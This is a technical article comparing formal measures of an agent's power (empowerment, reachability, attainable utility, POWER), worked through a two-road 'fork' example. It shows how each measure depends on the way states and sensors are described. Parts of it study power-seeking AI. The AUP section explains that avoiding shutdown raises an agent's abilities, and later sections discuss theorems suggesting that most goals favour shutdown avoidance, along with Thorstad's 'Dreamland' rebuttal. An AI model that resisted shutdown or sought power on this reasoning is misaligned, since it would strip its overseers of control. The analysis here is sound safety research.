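# How Measures of Power Depend on the Way States Are Described: Empowerment, Attainable Utility and Reachability

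## States, sensors and three ways of scoring power

In decision theory and the study of artificial agents, a measure of power is a number for how much an agent could do from its current state. Someone with money, tools and an open road can bring about more outcomes than someone in a locked room, whatever either of them wants. Since 2005, researchers in separate lines of work have proposed several formulas that make this comparison exact. Empowerment comes from artificial life, where its inventors wanted a general drive for organisms and robots that have no particular task. Reachability and attainable-utility penalties come from research on keeping a learning agent from causing damage while pursuing its goal. POWER (capitalized in the literature) comes from an attempt to prove theorems about when agents gain by keeping their options open.

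All of these formulas start from a list of the states the world can be in. A modeller has to choose this list and can describe the same room in different ways, for example by recording whether a lamp is lit or by leaving the lamp out. Some scores change with the list, even though the room is the same.

### The model and the fork

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of landing in each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. To turn the model into a task, we add a reward function, which gives each state a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward by γ for every step the agent has to wait for it. A reward of 1 at every step then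 adds up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), or 10 when γ is 0.9. The optimal value V∗(s) is the largest discounted total that the agent can expect from state s under any policy. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) studies the rewardless MDP, which leaves out the reward function and so describes what an agent can do without giving it a goal.

An agent does not always perceive the whole state. Its sensors give it an observation, and different states can produce the same observation. For example, a robot whose only sensor is a forward-facing camera cannot tell whether there is a box behind it.

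The running example, called the fork, is about as small as a world with a choice can be. An agent in a start state has two actions. One always leads to an end state L and the other always leads to an end state R. Once the agent reaches either end state, it stays there whatever it does. Only L and R can have rewards. The agent's sensors show its position.

### Counting what the agent can reach

The crudest score counts the states an agent can reach. Turner and colleagues write REACH(s, a) for the set of states that the agent has a positive probability of visiting after it takes action a in state s. From the start of the fork the agent can reach two end states, and from L it can reach only L. A plain count is weak because a state the agent would reach once in a million tries adds as much as one it can reach easily.

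Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the yes-or-no with a degree. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[γᵣ^N],

where N is the number of steps that the agent needs to get from x to y under π, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. With γᵣ = 0.9, a state that lies three certain steps away has reachability 0.729. A state that the agent can never reach has 0. With γᵣ = 1 the formula reduces to the best achievable probability of ever getting there.

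What they wanted was a penalty for side effects, such as the vase an agent breaks because it stands on the shortest path. A simple penalty for making the old state unreachable works badly: it hits its maximum with the first irreversible act, so a hundred broken vases cost no more than one. Relative reachability therefore averages the loss over every state in the model:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

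Here s is the agent's current state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, and |S| is the number of states on the list. Gains do not offset losses.

The choice of baseline also affects the agent's behavior. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent other people's irreversible acts, and in a toy sushi restaurant it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before the customer can eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, the agent may rescue a vase from a belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

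Suppose the agent at the fork has gone left, and the baseline is that it waited. With γᵣ = 1, the reachability of the start and of R has dropped from 1 to 0, while that of L has stayed at 1, so the average loss over the three states is 2/3. A modeller who leaves the start out of the average, because nobody cares about being there, gets 1/2 for the same action.

### Empowerment: information from actions to sensors

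Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv's *Empowerment* (2005) proposed measuring an agent's control by treating its actions as messages. The actions are the input, the world is the channel, and the later reading of the agent's own sensors is the output. The more one can infer about the actions from that reading, the more control the agent has. Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) introduces this as a measure of being prepared, using the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can decide this without considering every life they might lead with and without it.

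Information theory makes this exact. The entropy of a variable S, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the uncertainty about it in bits: 1 for a fair coin, 0.469 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, 0 for a certainty. The mutual information between actions A and readings S is the uncertainty about S that knowing A removes:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

Suppose the agent at the fork tosses a fair coin to decide between left and right. Beforehand there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where it will end up, and given the action there is none, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the agent goes left nine times in ten, the figure falls to 0.469 bits, and if it always goes left, to 0. The fork is the same throughout; only the agent's habits differ. Channel capacity removes the habits by taking the maximum over all the ways in which the agent might choose, and empowerment is that capacity for the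 agent's next n actions:

Empₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₜ₊ₙ | s).

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) distinguishes potential empowerment, the control an agent could have from a state, from effective empowerment, the degree to which its actual policy informs its future state. An agent that always turns left at the fork has 1 bit of potential empowerment there but no effective empowerment. From here on, "empowerment" alone means potential empowerment.

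Noise lowers the capacity. Suppose the right-hand road is icy, so that "right" takes the agent to R only half the time and otherwise to L, while "left" stays reliable. Choosing the two actions with equal probability now gives 0.311 bits. The maximum is log₂(5/4), about 0.322 bits, reached by choosing "right" two times in five, which is less than half the time because "right" is unreliable. In larger worlds, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution iteratively.

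Without noise, every action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S | A) is zero and the formula becomes a count again. The agent maximizes H(S) by choosing among sequences so that all reachable readings are equally likely, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct readings it can reach. That gives log₂ 2 = 1 bit at the start of the fork, for any n, and log₂ 1 = 0 at L. Empowerment can be at most the logarithm of the number of action sequences, and *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) notes that it reaches this maximum when every action has a different outcome. Usually it is much lower. In the maze world that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can step in four directions or stay put, so five steps allow 3,125 sequences, for a maximum of 11.6 bits. On an open floor those sequences end on only 61 different squares, so empowerment is 5.9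 bits.

The logarithm counts distinct sensor readings, so empowerment depends on when two readings are distinct. Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page in a book. Turning it with the left hand and turning it with the right have the same result for someone who looks only at the page, but different results for someone who also feels which hand moves. They define what an agent does by the differences the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a certain neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect of this, the ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

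Later work makes the sensor an explicit setting. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a matrix that selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control, with the full state as a special case. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) separates empowerment over states from empowerment over observations and shows that sensing is a bottleneck, because the two can be equal only if the sensor distinguishes all the final states the agent would use. For example, if an agent at the fork has only one sensor, a light that comes on when it reaches either end, it has 1 bit of empowerment over states and 0 over observations.

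The definition of empowerment has two more settings. The first is whether the agent fixes its whole action sequence in advance, as Salge and colleagues assume for simplicity, or can react along the way, as in the closed-loop version of *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026). The second is the horizon n. Turner and colleagues object that any choice of n is arbitrary, and give an example of a tiny world where the score keeps alternating between even and odd n, so it has no limit as n grows. They also give an example of two worlds with equal empowerment at every n, although the agent in one has more control over the states it passes through. They allow that a capacity covering whole trajectories might fix this, and the 2005 definition already let a modeller use a sequence of readings instead of only the last one.

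Another criticism, from *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is that empowerment is "inappropriately sensitive to the action encoding". This applies when the encoding changes how much the agent can do in one step. For example, if one action combines two moves of the maze, the agent can reach more squares in the same n steps. But adding a second button that does exactly what "left" does would not change the capacity.

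### Value over many goals

Counts and capacities treat all distinguishable outcomes alike. The alternative is to take a range of goals and work out how well the agent could do at each of them. A goal here is a reward function Rᵢ, and Q_Rᵢ(s, a) is the best discounted total that the agent can expect on that goal if it first takes action a in state s. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, is the method of *Conservative Agency*. It penalizes an action by the amount it shifts these values relative to doing nothing, which the symbol ∅ stands for:

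PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Q_Rᵢ(s, a) − Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅)|.

This penalty is divided by the total Σᵢ Q_Rᵢ(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary goals cancel, then multiplied by λ and subtracted from the agent's reward for its real task. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. The absolute value penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. This matters when an agent is about to be switched off, because avoiding shutdown would increase its ability to pursue every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that.

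Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP that has one auxiliary goal per state, gives a reward of 1 for reaching that state, and counts only losses. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli tested AUP in five small grid worlds, using auxiliary goals that gave each state a random reward between 0 and 1. As few as five such goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects, although the version that learned without a model of its world failed one test, in which it should have left an off-switch alone. Giving each state a random reward is convenient, but it also makes the score depend on which states are listed.

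POWER averages over goals at a single state. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains it in stages. If the reward function is known, a first stab at the power of a state is its optimal value. If the reward function is uncertain, the natural replacement is the expected optimal value. Turner and colleagues then make two corrections:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s, γ) − R(s)],

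where the expectation runs over a distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent collects it merely for being there and has no control over that. The factor (1−γ)/γ turns a total that grows without bound as γ approaches 1 into an average reward per step. Their standard illustration is an IID reward prior, which draws each state's reward independently from the same distribution, usually the uniform one on [0, 1].

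An agent at the fork that knows the rewards r_L and r_R goes to the better end and stays, so V∗ − R(start) = (γ/(1−γ)) · max(r_L, r_R). The factor (1−γ)/γ in the definition of POWER cancels γ/(1−γ), so POWER is the expected maximum of two uniform draws. The chance that both draws lie below x is x², so the maximum has density 2x and mean ∫₀¹ 2x² dx = 2/3. This holds for every γ below 1 and in the limit as γ approaches 1. At L the agent has no choice left, so POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2.

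The same arithmetic relates POWER to AUP. Going left lowers the best attainable reward from max(r_L, r_R) to r_L, an average loss of 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. The AUP penalty compares going left with waiting one step, and it measures this loss as a discounted total instead of an average per step. With uniformly random goals and γ close to 1, the average change per goal is about (1/6)/(1−γ), or between 16 and 17 at γ = 0.99. Multiplying this by POWER's factor (1−γ)/γ gives about 1/6 again.

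With m equally reachable end states, POWER equals m/(m+1), which approaches 1 as m grows, while empowerment equals log₂ m, which grows without limit. POWER also depends on what one assumes about goals. Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution with all its reward on a dead end gives that dead end the most POWER, so their theorems compare how a state ranks across all permutations of rewards among states. Because the definition assumes optimal play, it also implies that a person has the power to pick the winning lottery ticket. They offer a variant that uses only the policies the agent actually knows.

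These are the scores from which every later comparison starts, with the icy fork included because the scores part ways there:

| Position | End states in reach | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the fork | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 |
| Start of the icy fork | 2 | 0.322 bits | 7/12 |
| At L | 1 | 0 bits | 1/2 |

The agent now chooses between r_L for certain and an even gamble on r_L and r_R, so its average is 1/2 plus half of 1/6, or 7/12.

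### The same fork, described differently

Ice on the road changes the agent's situation, so a measure of power should change with it, and two of the three scores do. Problems arise when a modeller changes only how the road, the agent and its abilities are described, while the things themselves stay the same.

A split replaces one state with several. If there is a lamp at L, "at L" can become "at L, lamp lit" and "at L, lamp dark". This is a chance split if a draught determines whether the lamp is lit, and a chosen split if the agent has a switch. A merge combines several states into one, as when a modeller records only that the agent has arrived. Relabelling changes names and codes, so that L becomes "west" or the sensor outputs 1 instead of 0. A finer grid divides positions and other continuous quantities into smaller cells. If L is a stretch of beach, for example, a model might divide it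 into centimetres instead of metres. A modeller can also add time or history to the state, so that "at L, fifth step" and "at L, sixth step" are different states and the agent never visits any state twice.

If a score changes when the same environment is described differently, it partly measures the notation. For example, two engineers who model the same factory at different levels of detail could give their robots the same task and the same AUP penalty formula, and find that one robot avoids an action the other takes. Redescription can also change which environment scores higher. A three-way fork beats a two-way fork on every score above, unless someone describes the ends of the two-way fork in more detail.

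A good measure need not ignore every one of these changes. An agent with a light switch at L can do something that the coarser model left out, and whether the omission matters depends on whether anyone cares about the lamp. If a draught changes the lamp instead, the agent gains no new choice, even though the list of states is the same.

Some designers have noticed this problem and worked around it. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which scores human power in bits, does not identify goals with single end states, partly because such a set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), Takahashi and Hayashi propose rating machines by empowerment per joule of energy. They accept that their figures are relative to a benchmark, and they require anyone who reports one to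 state the coarse-graining, the noise model and the horizon behind it. This is enough for comparing two robots on one test bench, where both sides can agree on the coarse-graining beforehand, but it does not help people who disagree about which coarse-graining is right.

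## Splitting one state into copies

Suppose there is a lamp at the right-hand end of the fork, and the list of states has two entries in place of R, with the lamp lit in R1 and dark in R2. The roads are the same as before. R1 and R2 are both end states, so the lamp never changes once the agent has arrived. The agent's sensors show the lamp as well as the position.

In the chance split, the draught leaves the lamp lit half the time. In the chosen split, the switch is at the entrance, so the agent has three options at the start: go left, go right and light the lamp, or go right and leave it dark.

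### A lamp that a draught controls

The plain count of reachable end states rises from 2 to 3, although the agent can't do anything new. Adding up the best probability of reaching each state instead still gives 2, because the agent can reach L for certain and R1 and R2 with probability 1/2 each. The total would be 2 however many versions of R the modeller listed.

The relative reachability penalty of Krakovna and colleagues does not use that sum, and it does change. With γᵣ = 1 and the start on the list, the penalty for each road was 2/3 before the chance split. After the split, an agent that goes left loses the start (1) and the half-chances of R1 and R2 (1/2 each), a total of 2 over four states, so its penalty is 1/2. An agent that goes right and finds the lamp lit loses the start (1), L (1) and the half-chance of R2 (1/2), a total of 2.5 over four states, so its penalty is 5/8. Its chance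 of being at R1 has risen from 1/2 to 1, but the penalty counts only losses. The draught has therefore made the penalty higher for going right than for going left. The AUP penalty stays equal for the two roads because Turner and colleagues, in *Conservative Agency*, compare Q-values, which average over the chance outcomes before the subtraction.

Empowerment does not change. If the agent tosses a fair coin between left and right, its sensors will show L half the time and each version of R a quarter of the time, so H(S) is 1.5 bits. Given "left" there is no uncertainty left, and given "right" there is 1 bit about the lamp, so H(S | A) is 0.5 bits. The difference is 1 bit, as before. In general,

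I(A; place, lamp) = I(A; place) + I(A; lamp | place),

and the last term is zero whenever the lamp is independent of the action once we know the place. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, make the same point about sensors: an agent can ignore any aspect of the world that it cannot influence without changing its empowerment.

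POWER falls. An agent that knows the rewards now compares r_L with the average m = (r₁ + r₂)/2, because going right is an even gamble on r₁ and r₂. For a given m, a uniform r_L lies below m with probability m, so the better of the two is worth m·m + (1 − m²)/2 = (1 + m²)/2 on average. The mean of m² is the squared mean plus the variance, and averaging two uniform draws halves the variance from 1/12 to 1/24:

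POWER = (1 + 1/4 + 1/24)/2 = 31/48 ≈ 0.646.

With the undivided variance of 1/12 the same formula gives back the old 2/3. With k versions of R, all equally likely, it gives 5/8 + 1/(24k), which sinks towards 5/8 as the modeller adds detail. The direction does not depend on the uniform distribution. For any rewards,

max(r_L, (r₁ + r₂)/2) ≤ ½ max(r_L, r₁) + ½ max(r_L, r₂),

and under any IID prior the right-hand side averages out to the POWER of the unsplit fork. A chance split can therefore never raise POWER.

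The drop can be justified if somebody cares whether the lamp is lit. Part of what matters at R is then beyond the agent's control, and the old model left that out. But the IID prior assumes that the lamp matters under every goal, and as much as the difference between L and R. If r₁ and r₂ were always equal, POWER would stay at 2/3. A modeller can always add another detail that the agent does not control, such as the dust on the lampshade, and each one lowers POWER a little more.

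### A lamp with a switch

In the chosen split, the agent can reach any of three end states with certainty. The number of reachable end states is 3, the probabilities of reaching each one add up to 3, empowerment is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and POWER, the expected best of three uniform draws, is 3/4.

The scores should rise somewhat, because the switch is a real ability that the old model left out. The problem is that they rise by exactly as much as they would if someone built a third road from the start to a new town.

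A switch that works nine times in ten falls between a reliable switch and a draught. Going left is still a perfectly reliable message. The unreliable switch can carry 1 bit minus the 0.469 bits of entropy in a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, or 0.531 bits. Because readings from the two roads never overlap, the capacities combine to log₂(2⁰ + 2^0.531) ≈ 1.29 bits. For POWER, the best the agent can get on the right is nine tenths of the larger reward plus one tenth of the smaller, and the better of left and right averages 0.726.

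| Description of the right-hand end | End states in reach | Sum of best reaching probabilities | Empowerment | POWER | Average loss on being sent to L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 2 | 2 | 1 bit | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Two states, draught | 3 | 2 | 1 bit | 31/48 | 7/48 |
| Two states, switch that works nine times in ten | 3 | 2.8 | 1.29 bits | 0.726 | 0.226 |
| Two states, reliable switch | 3 | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 | 1/4 |

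The last column is POWER at the start minus the 1/2 that remains at L. AUP penalizes this quantity, apart from the discounting. The penalty still depends on the list after it is divided by the agent's total ability. With many random goals on the end states and γ close to 1, the scaled penalty for going left is (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 in the original fork, 1/3 after the chosen split and 7/31 ≈ 0.23 after the chance split.

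Splitting a state can change the penalty enough to change what an agent does. Turner and colleagues ran their AUP agents with λ = 0.67 by default. At that setting, the penalty for going left is 0.168 in the original fork, 0.223 after the chosen split and 0.151 after the chance split. If the agent's task gives a reward of 0.2 for going left, the agent goes left in the original model. It stays put if the model includes a lamp switch at the other end of the fork, because waiting has no penalty. If the reward is 0.16, the agent with the original model stays put and the agent whose model includes the draught goes left.

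### Reversing a ranking

Splitting a state into copies can change how states rank against each other, as well as the size of their scores. For example, if one junction has three roads and another has two, all leading to different places, the three-road junction has higher POWER (0.75 against 0.67) and higher empowerment (1.58 bits against 1). If one end of the two-road junction is then listed as three states that the agent can choose between, such as three parking spaces, that junction has four ends. Its POWER rises to 0.80 and its empowerment to 2 bits, so it ranks above the three-road junction on both measures.

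Chance splits can also reverse the order, but only for POWER. If the two-road junction stays the same and each end of the three-road junction is described as three equally likely states, depending on the weather, each of the three roads is worth the average of three draws. The expected best of these three averages is about 0.642, just below the two-road junction's 0.667. Empowerment still ranks the three-road junction first.

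Splitting cannot reverse the order of two states if every end open to the weaker one is also open to the stronger one. Splitting an end then helps both, and the agent at the stronger state can still do everything it could do from the weaker one, so no split can put L above the start of the fork. Where two states lead to different places, a modeller who adds enough copies can put either one on top. The upper bound on POWER also depends on the number of states. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER cannot exceed the expected highest reward on the whole list of states. With N states and uniform rewards, that bound is N/(N+1), which rises as the list gets longer.

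### Why the scores rise together

Under chosen splits, the count, empowerment and POWER all rise. Empowerment and the count rise together because noiseless empowerment is the logarithm of a count. POWER averages value over a distribution of goals, and for at least one such distribution it equals the same logarithm plus a constant.

Suppose the agent can pick any of n end states, and each has an independent reward from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The best of the n rewards is below x only if all of them are:

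P(best ≤ x) = [exp(−e^(−x))]ⁿ = exp(−n·e^(−x)) = exp(−e^(−(x − ln n))).

This is the same distribution moved to the right by ln n. The standard Gumbel has mean 0.577 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), so

average best reward = ln n + 0.577.

If the sensors distinguish all the end states, the average best reward is therefore 0.693 times the empowerment in bits, plus 0.577. This average is 0.577 at L, 1.270 at the start of the fork and 1.676 after the chosen split.

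This is not strictly POWER, because Turner and colleagues define POWER only for reward distributions with bounded support, which guarantees that the expectation exists, and Gumbel rewards are unbounded. The expectation exists for Gumbel rewards too, so the formula still works. With a bounded distribution, POWER cannot keep growing like the logarithm of n. With uniform rewards, going from 2 end states to 3 adds 0.083 to POWER, while going from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0001. The ordering is the same, however, because the expected best of n independent draws rises with n for any distribution that isn't a single fixed value. For a noiseless choice among end states, then, all three scores increase with n, so their agreement that one state has more power than another counts as only one piece of evidence.

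The link between empowerment and average value under Gumbel rewards no longer holds when outcomes are noisy. If chance decides which copy the agent reaches, splitting a state doesn't change empowerment, but the inequality above implies that it lowers the average value under Gumbel rewards, just as it does under uniform ones.

### Copies in the counting of reward functions

The main theorems of Turner and colleagues seem to avoid choosing a distribution over goals, but they still depend on the list of states, because they compare permutations of rewards among those states. The set of all permutations of a reward function is its orbit. An action "tends" to be optimal, or is optimal for "most" reward functions, if in every orbit it is optimal under at least as many permutations as its rival.

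Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), give a small example from the video game Pac-Man. Going left means death by ghost, and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Dying is best in two of them, and surviving is best in the other four.

The fork behaves in the same way. With one reward for L and another for R, there are two permutations, and each road wins one. If R is split into two states that the agent can choose between, and the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, the right-hand road wins four of the six permutations. Turner and his co-authors conjectured in the first of these papers that such ratios scale, so that if going right gives 500 times as many options, it is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions. Turner and Tadepalli prove this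 conjecture. For each reward function that favours the smaller set, they construct n different ones that favour the larger set by swapping rewards between states. They derive the same bound for agents that are not optimal, such as those that minimize utility, choose at random among good-enough outcomes, or merely choose better outcomes more often. So a modeller who splits R into 500 versions in this way gets a 500-to-1 majority for going right with all of these agents.

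A goal that ignores the lamp might give a reward of 10 at L and 0 at both R1 and R2. Permuting these rewards gives two more goals, one that rewards only the lit lamp and one that rewards only the dark lamp, and the agent goes right under both. These two make up the majority of the orbit because R1 and R2 are separate entries, whether or not anyone considers such goals likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they give every permutation the same weight when they say "most", although designers may be more likely to specify some than others.

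A chance split affects the count differently. With rewards of 10, 0 and 0, the right-hand road is optimal in two of the three permutations, because an even chance of 10 or 0 is better than a certain 0. With rewards of 10, 10 and 0, the left-hand road is optimal in two of the three. The definition requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so neither road is optimal for "most" reward functions, whereas in the original fork the two were tied. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make the symmetry conditions of their theorems hard to satisfy.

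The number of listed states also matters in Turner and Tadepalli's example of an agent playing the game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent picks its favourite among all the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps. They argue that it tends to leave the first room because far more screens are available outside it, partly because more combinations of points and inventory are possible there. Permutations of the rewards that make the agent leave outnumber those that make it stay by a factor of at least the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. But a screen with 300 points and one with 400 count as different only because the game displays the score. When they attach rewards to the items the agent holds instead of to whole screens, they show only that at least as many permutations favour leaving as staying.

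David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, uses copies to challenge the best-known conclusion drawn from these theorems, that most goals give an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In the model, shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, so any room with several states outnumbers it. Thorstad replaces it with "Dreamland", a large network where the agent can step between any two states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most reward functions. Its states can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

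Thorstad offers defenders of the theorem two replies, each with a drawback. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them alike. He is sympathetic to this second reply, but points out that defenders who make it give up the style of argument that had made shutdown look unattractive, since a single shutdown state and a big network of near-identical states would then call for the same behaviour.

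Dreamland would be new machinery, while the lamp was there all along and only the list of states changed. This difference matters for whether Dreamland would work as a safety measure, but it doesn't affect the count, which is the same for a real network and a padded list. A defender could say that the agent's sensors rule out imagined copies, or that similar options should count for less, but both replies use information that a bare list of states does not contain.

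### Copies of actions

Giving the agent a second "left" button, without changing the states, changes none of the scores. The agent can still reach the same states with the same maximum probabilities. POWER is calculated from the best policy for each goal, and a second way to carry out the same policy does not make it any better. Empowerment stays the same because H(S) and H(S | A) depend on how often the agent goes left, not on how it divides its presses between two identical buttons. An agent that pressed all three buttons equally often would go left two-thirds of the time and transmit only 0.918 bits, but the capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing buttons, and the agent reaches it by pressing "right" half the time.

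Turner and colleagues describe a world with 10^(10^10) actions and only five end states, so almost all the actions duplicate one another. With rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and γ = 1, POWER at the start is 5/6, the expected maximum of five draws, regardless of the number of actions. Duplicating states has a different effect from duplicating actions because the definitions take a maximum over actions but count the states or give each state its own reward.

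Duplicates can still affect what an agent manages to do or estimate. In the same example, two of the five end states can each be reached by only one action, and an agent learning by trial and error will almost certainly never find either. Turner and colleagues' variant of POWER, which uses only the policies the agent knows, gives 1/2 while the agent acts at random, 3/4 once it has found the other three end states, and 5/6 only if it knows every policy.

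Estimates of empowerment have a similar weakness. Salge and colleagues approximate it by trying a random sample of action sequences and counting the distinct outcomes. Their test cases include a world where ten outcomes are equally common and one where 91% of the sequences lead to a single outcome and 1% lead to each of the other nine. True empowerment is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits in both. Their formula gives about 9.9 distinct outcomes from 50 samples in the even world but only about 4.6 in the lopsided one, so the estimate there is about 2.2 bits. The complaint that empowerment is sensitive to the encoding of actions is fair when applied to a sampling estimate like this.

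The invariance also requires that rewards depend only on states. For the first move in Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli attach rewards to the five available actions and find that the four actions other than "down" are favored under at least four times as many permutations of those rewards as "down" is. Adding a second jump button would raise that factor to five. The formal definition of AUP also allows auxiliary rewards that depend on both states and actions, although the experiments in *Conservative Agency* used rewards on states only. Suppose a designer drew a separate random reward for every state-action pair, and each end of the fork had two buttons that did nothing. The average loss from going left would be 4/5 − 2/3 = 2/15, compared with 1/6 if each end had one button.

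## Relabelling and merging sensor readings

Splitting a state makes the list of states longer. A modeller can also rename the entries, which leaves the length unchanged, or merge several sensor readings into one, which shortens the list. Renaming never changes empowerment, and merging sensor readings never raises it. Both facts have short proofs. But merging can lower empowerment more at one position than at another, so it can change which of the two has more.

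### New names for the same readings

Written out in full, the mutual information between actions and readings is

I(A; S) = Σₐ Σₛ p(a) · p(s|a) · log₂ [p(s|a) / p(s)], with p(s) = Σₐ p(a) · p(s|a).

Only probabilities appear in this formula. Suppose a one-to-one code turns each reading s into g(s). The probability of g(s) after action a equals the old probability of s after a, so the terms in the sum keep their values and only their order changes. If the code renames actions instead, each probability distribution over the old actions corresponds to exactly one over the new actions, with the same mutual information. Empowerment is the maximum over the same set of numbers in both cases, so it doesn't change.

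A here stands for a whole action sequence, so the proof also covers a code that renames the buttons differently at each step. The code may also differ from place to place, since we calculate empowerment separately for each place. At the fork, the sensor can output 7 for L and 3 for R, or give positions in feet instead of metres, and the agent still has 1 bit of empowerment.

A drawback of this invariance is that a robot whose camera encrypts every image with a fixed key has the same empowerment as a robot with an ordinary camera, even if the first robot never learns to interpret its images. Channel capacity assumes that whoever reads the sensor knows exactly how likely each reading is after each action.

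Renaming states also leaves the count of reachable states and relative reachability unchanged, because both measures treat all listed states alike. It leaves POWER unchanged under an IID prior, which gives every state the same reward distribution whatever its name.

### A coarser sensor

Let T be a coarser reading that we can calculate from S. For example, S might show the place and the lamp while T shows only the place. T may include noise of its own, such as a blurred lens, as long as that noise has nothing to do with the action. The chain rule lets us split the information in S and T together in two ways:

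I(A; S, T) = I(A; S) + I(A; T | S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

Someone who knows S learns nothing more about the action from T, so I(A; T | S) is zero and

I(A; S) = I(A; T) + I(A; S | T).

Mutual information is never negative, so I(A; T) ≤ I(A; S). This is the data-processing inequality, and it holds for every probability distribution over actions. Under the distribution that maximizes information for the coarse sensor T, the fine sensor S carries at least as much information, so its own maximum is at least as high. Making a sensor coarser therefore never raises empowerment.

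Merging readings leaves empowerment unchanged when I(A; S | T) is zero for some way of choosing actions that is optimal with the fine sensor. This means that once the merged reading T is known, the fine reading S gives no further information about the action A. Dropping the lamp from the readings leaves the fork's empowerment at 1 bit if a draught controls the lamp, but lowers it from 1.58 bits to 1 if the agent has a switch for the lamp.

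The condition applies only at the optimum. Suppose a draught controls the lamp and the agent has a third action, wandering, which ends half the time at L and half the time at R with the lamp lit. The lamp is now informative, because the agent cannot have wandered if the lamp is dark. But an agent that sends as much information as possible never wanders, so the capacity is 1 bit with or without the lamp reading.

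### Scores keep their bound, rankings do not

Suppose an agent at position x can reach four cells in one row of a grid, and an agent at position y can reach three cells in one column. With a sensor that shows the exact cell, empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits at x and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits at y. With a sensor that shows only the row, it is 0 at x, because all four cells give the same reading, and still 1.58 at y. With a sensor that shows only the column, it is 2 at x and 0 at y. As the inequality requires, neither coarse sensor raises empowerment at either position, but which position has more depends on which coarse sensor the modeller picks.

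When positions are noiseless, x scores at least as high as y under every sensor if and only if x can reach every cell that y can, or y can reach only one cell and so scores 0. If x can reach every cell that y can, every reading available from y is also available from x. If y can reach some cell that x cannot, and at least one other cell, a sensor that shows only whether the agent is in the cell x cannot reach gives y 1 bit and x 0 bits. Two neighbouring squares on an open floor don't meet the condition, because each can reach squares within five steps that the other cannot.

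A similar condition preserves the order when outcomes are noisy. If an agent at x can imitate each action available at y by choosing at random among its own, x scores at least as high as y under every sensor. The agent at x could match y's score by imitating y's best message scheme, and its own best scheme does at least as well because the randomness in the imitation can only lose information.

Salge and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing only the agent's sensor changes which squares have the highest empowerment. The agent moves around an open grid with a box in the middle, and its empowerment is measured over five steps. If it can push the box and see where the box is, empowerment is highest near the box, because different routes to the same square leave the box in different places. If it can push the box but not see it, empowerment is the same on every square. The agent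 can bring about the same world states in both cases, but in the second case its readings merge states that differ only in the box's position.

If the box is fixed, it blocks the agent's way, and nearby squares score lower than distant ones. These scores are the same whether or not the agent can see the box. The squares around a box can therefore be the best on the grid, the worst, or no different from the rest. A modeller who wants the agent to value the box has to include it in the sensor readings.

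### Adding a variable to the readings

Suppose the modeller adds a variable U to the sensor reading. U adds nothing if it is independent of the action given the rest of the reading, as with the lamp in the draught and the position of the fixed box.

Sensing a variable the agent cannot affect can still raise its empowerment. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether the two buttons at the fork work normally or have swapped functions. Each button now leads to L half the time, so a sensor that shows only the place gives 0 bits. Now suppose the sensor also has a light that shows, on arrival, how the coin fell. The agent cannot influence the coin, and the light alone does not reveal which button the agent pressed. But the light and the place together identify the button, so empowerment rises to 1 bit. An uncontrollable variable adds nothing only if it also has no effect on how the agent's actions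 turn out.

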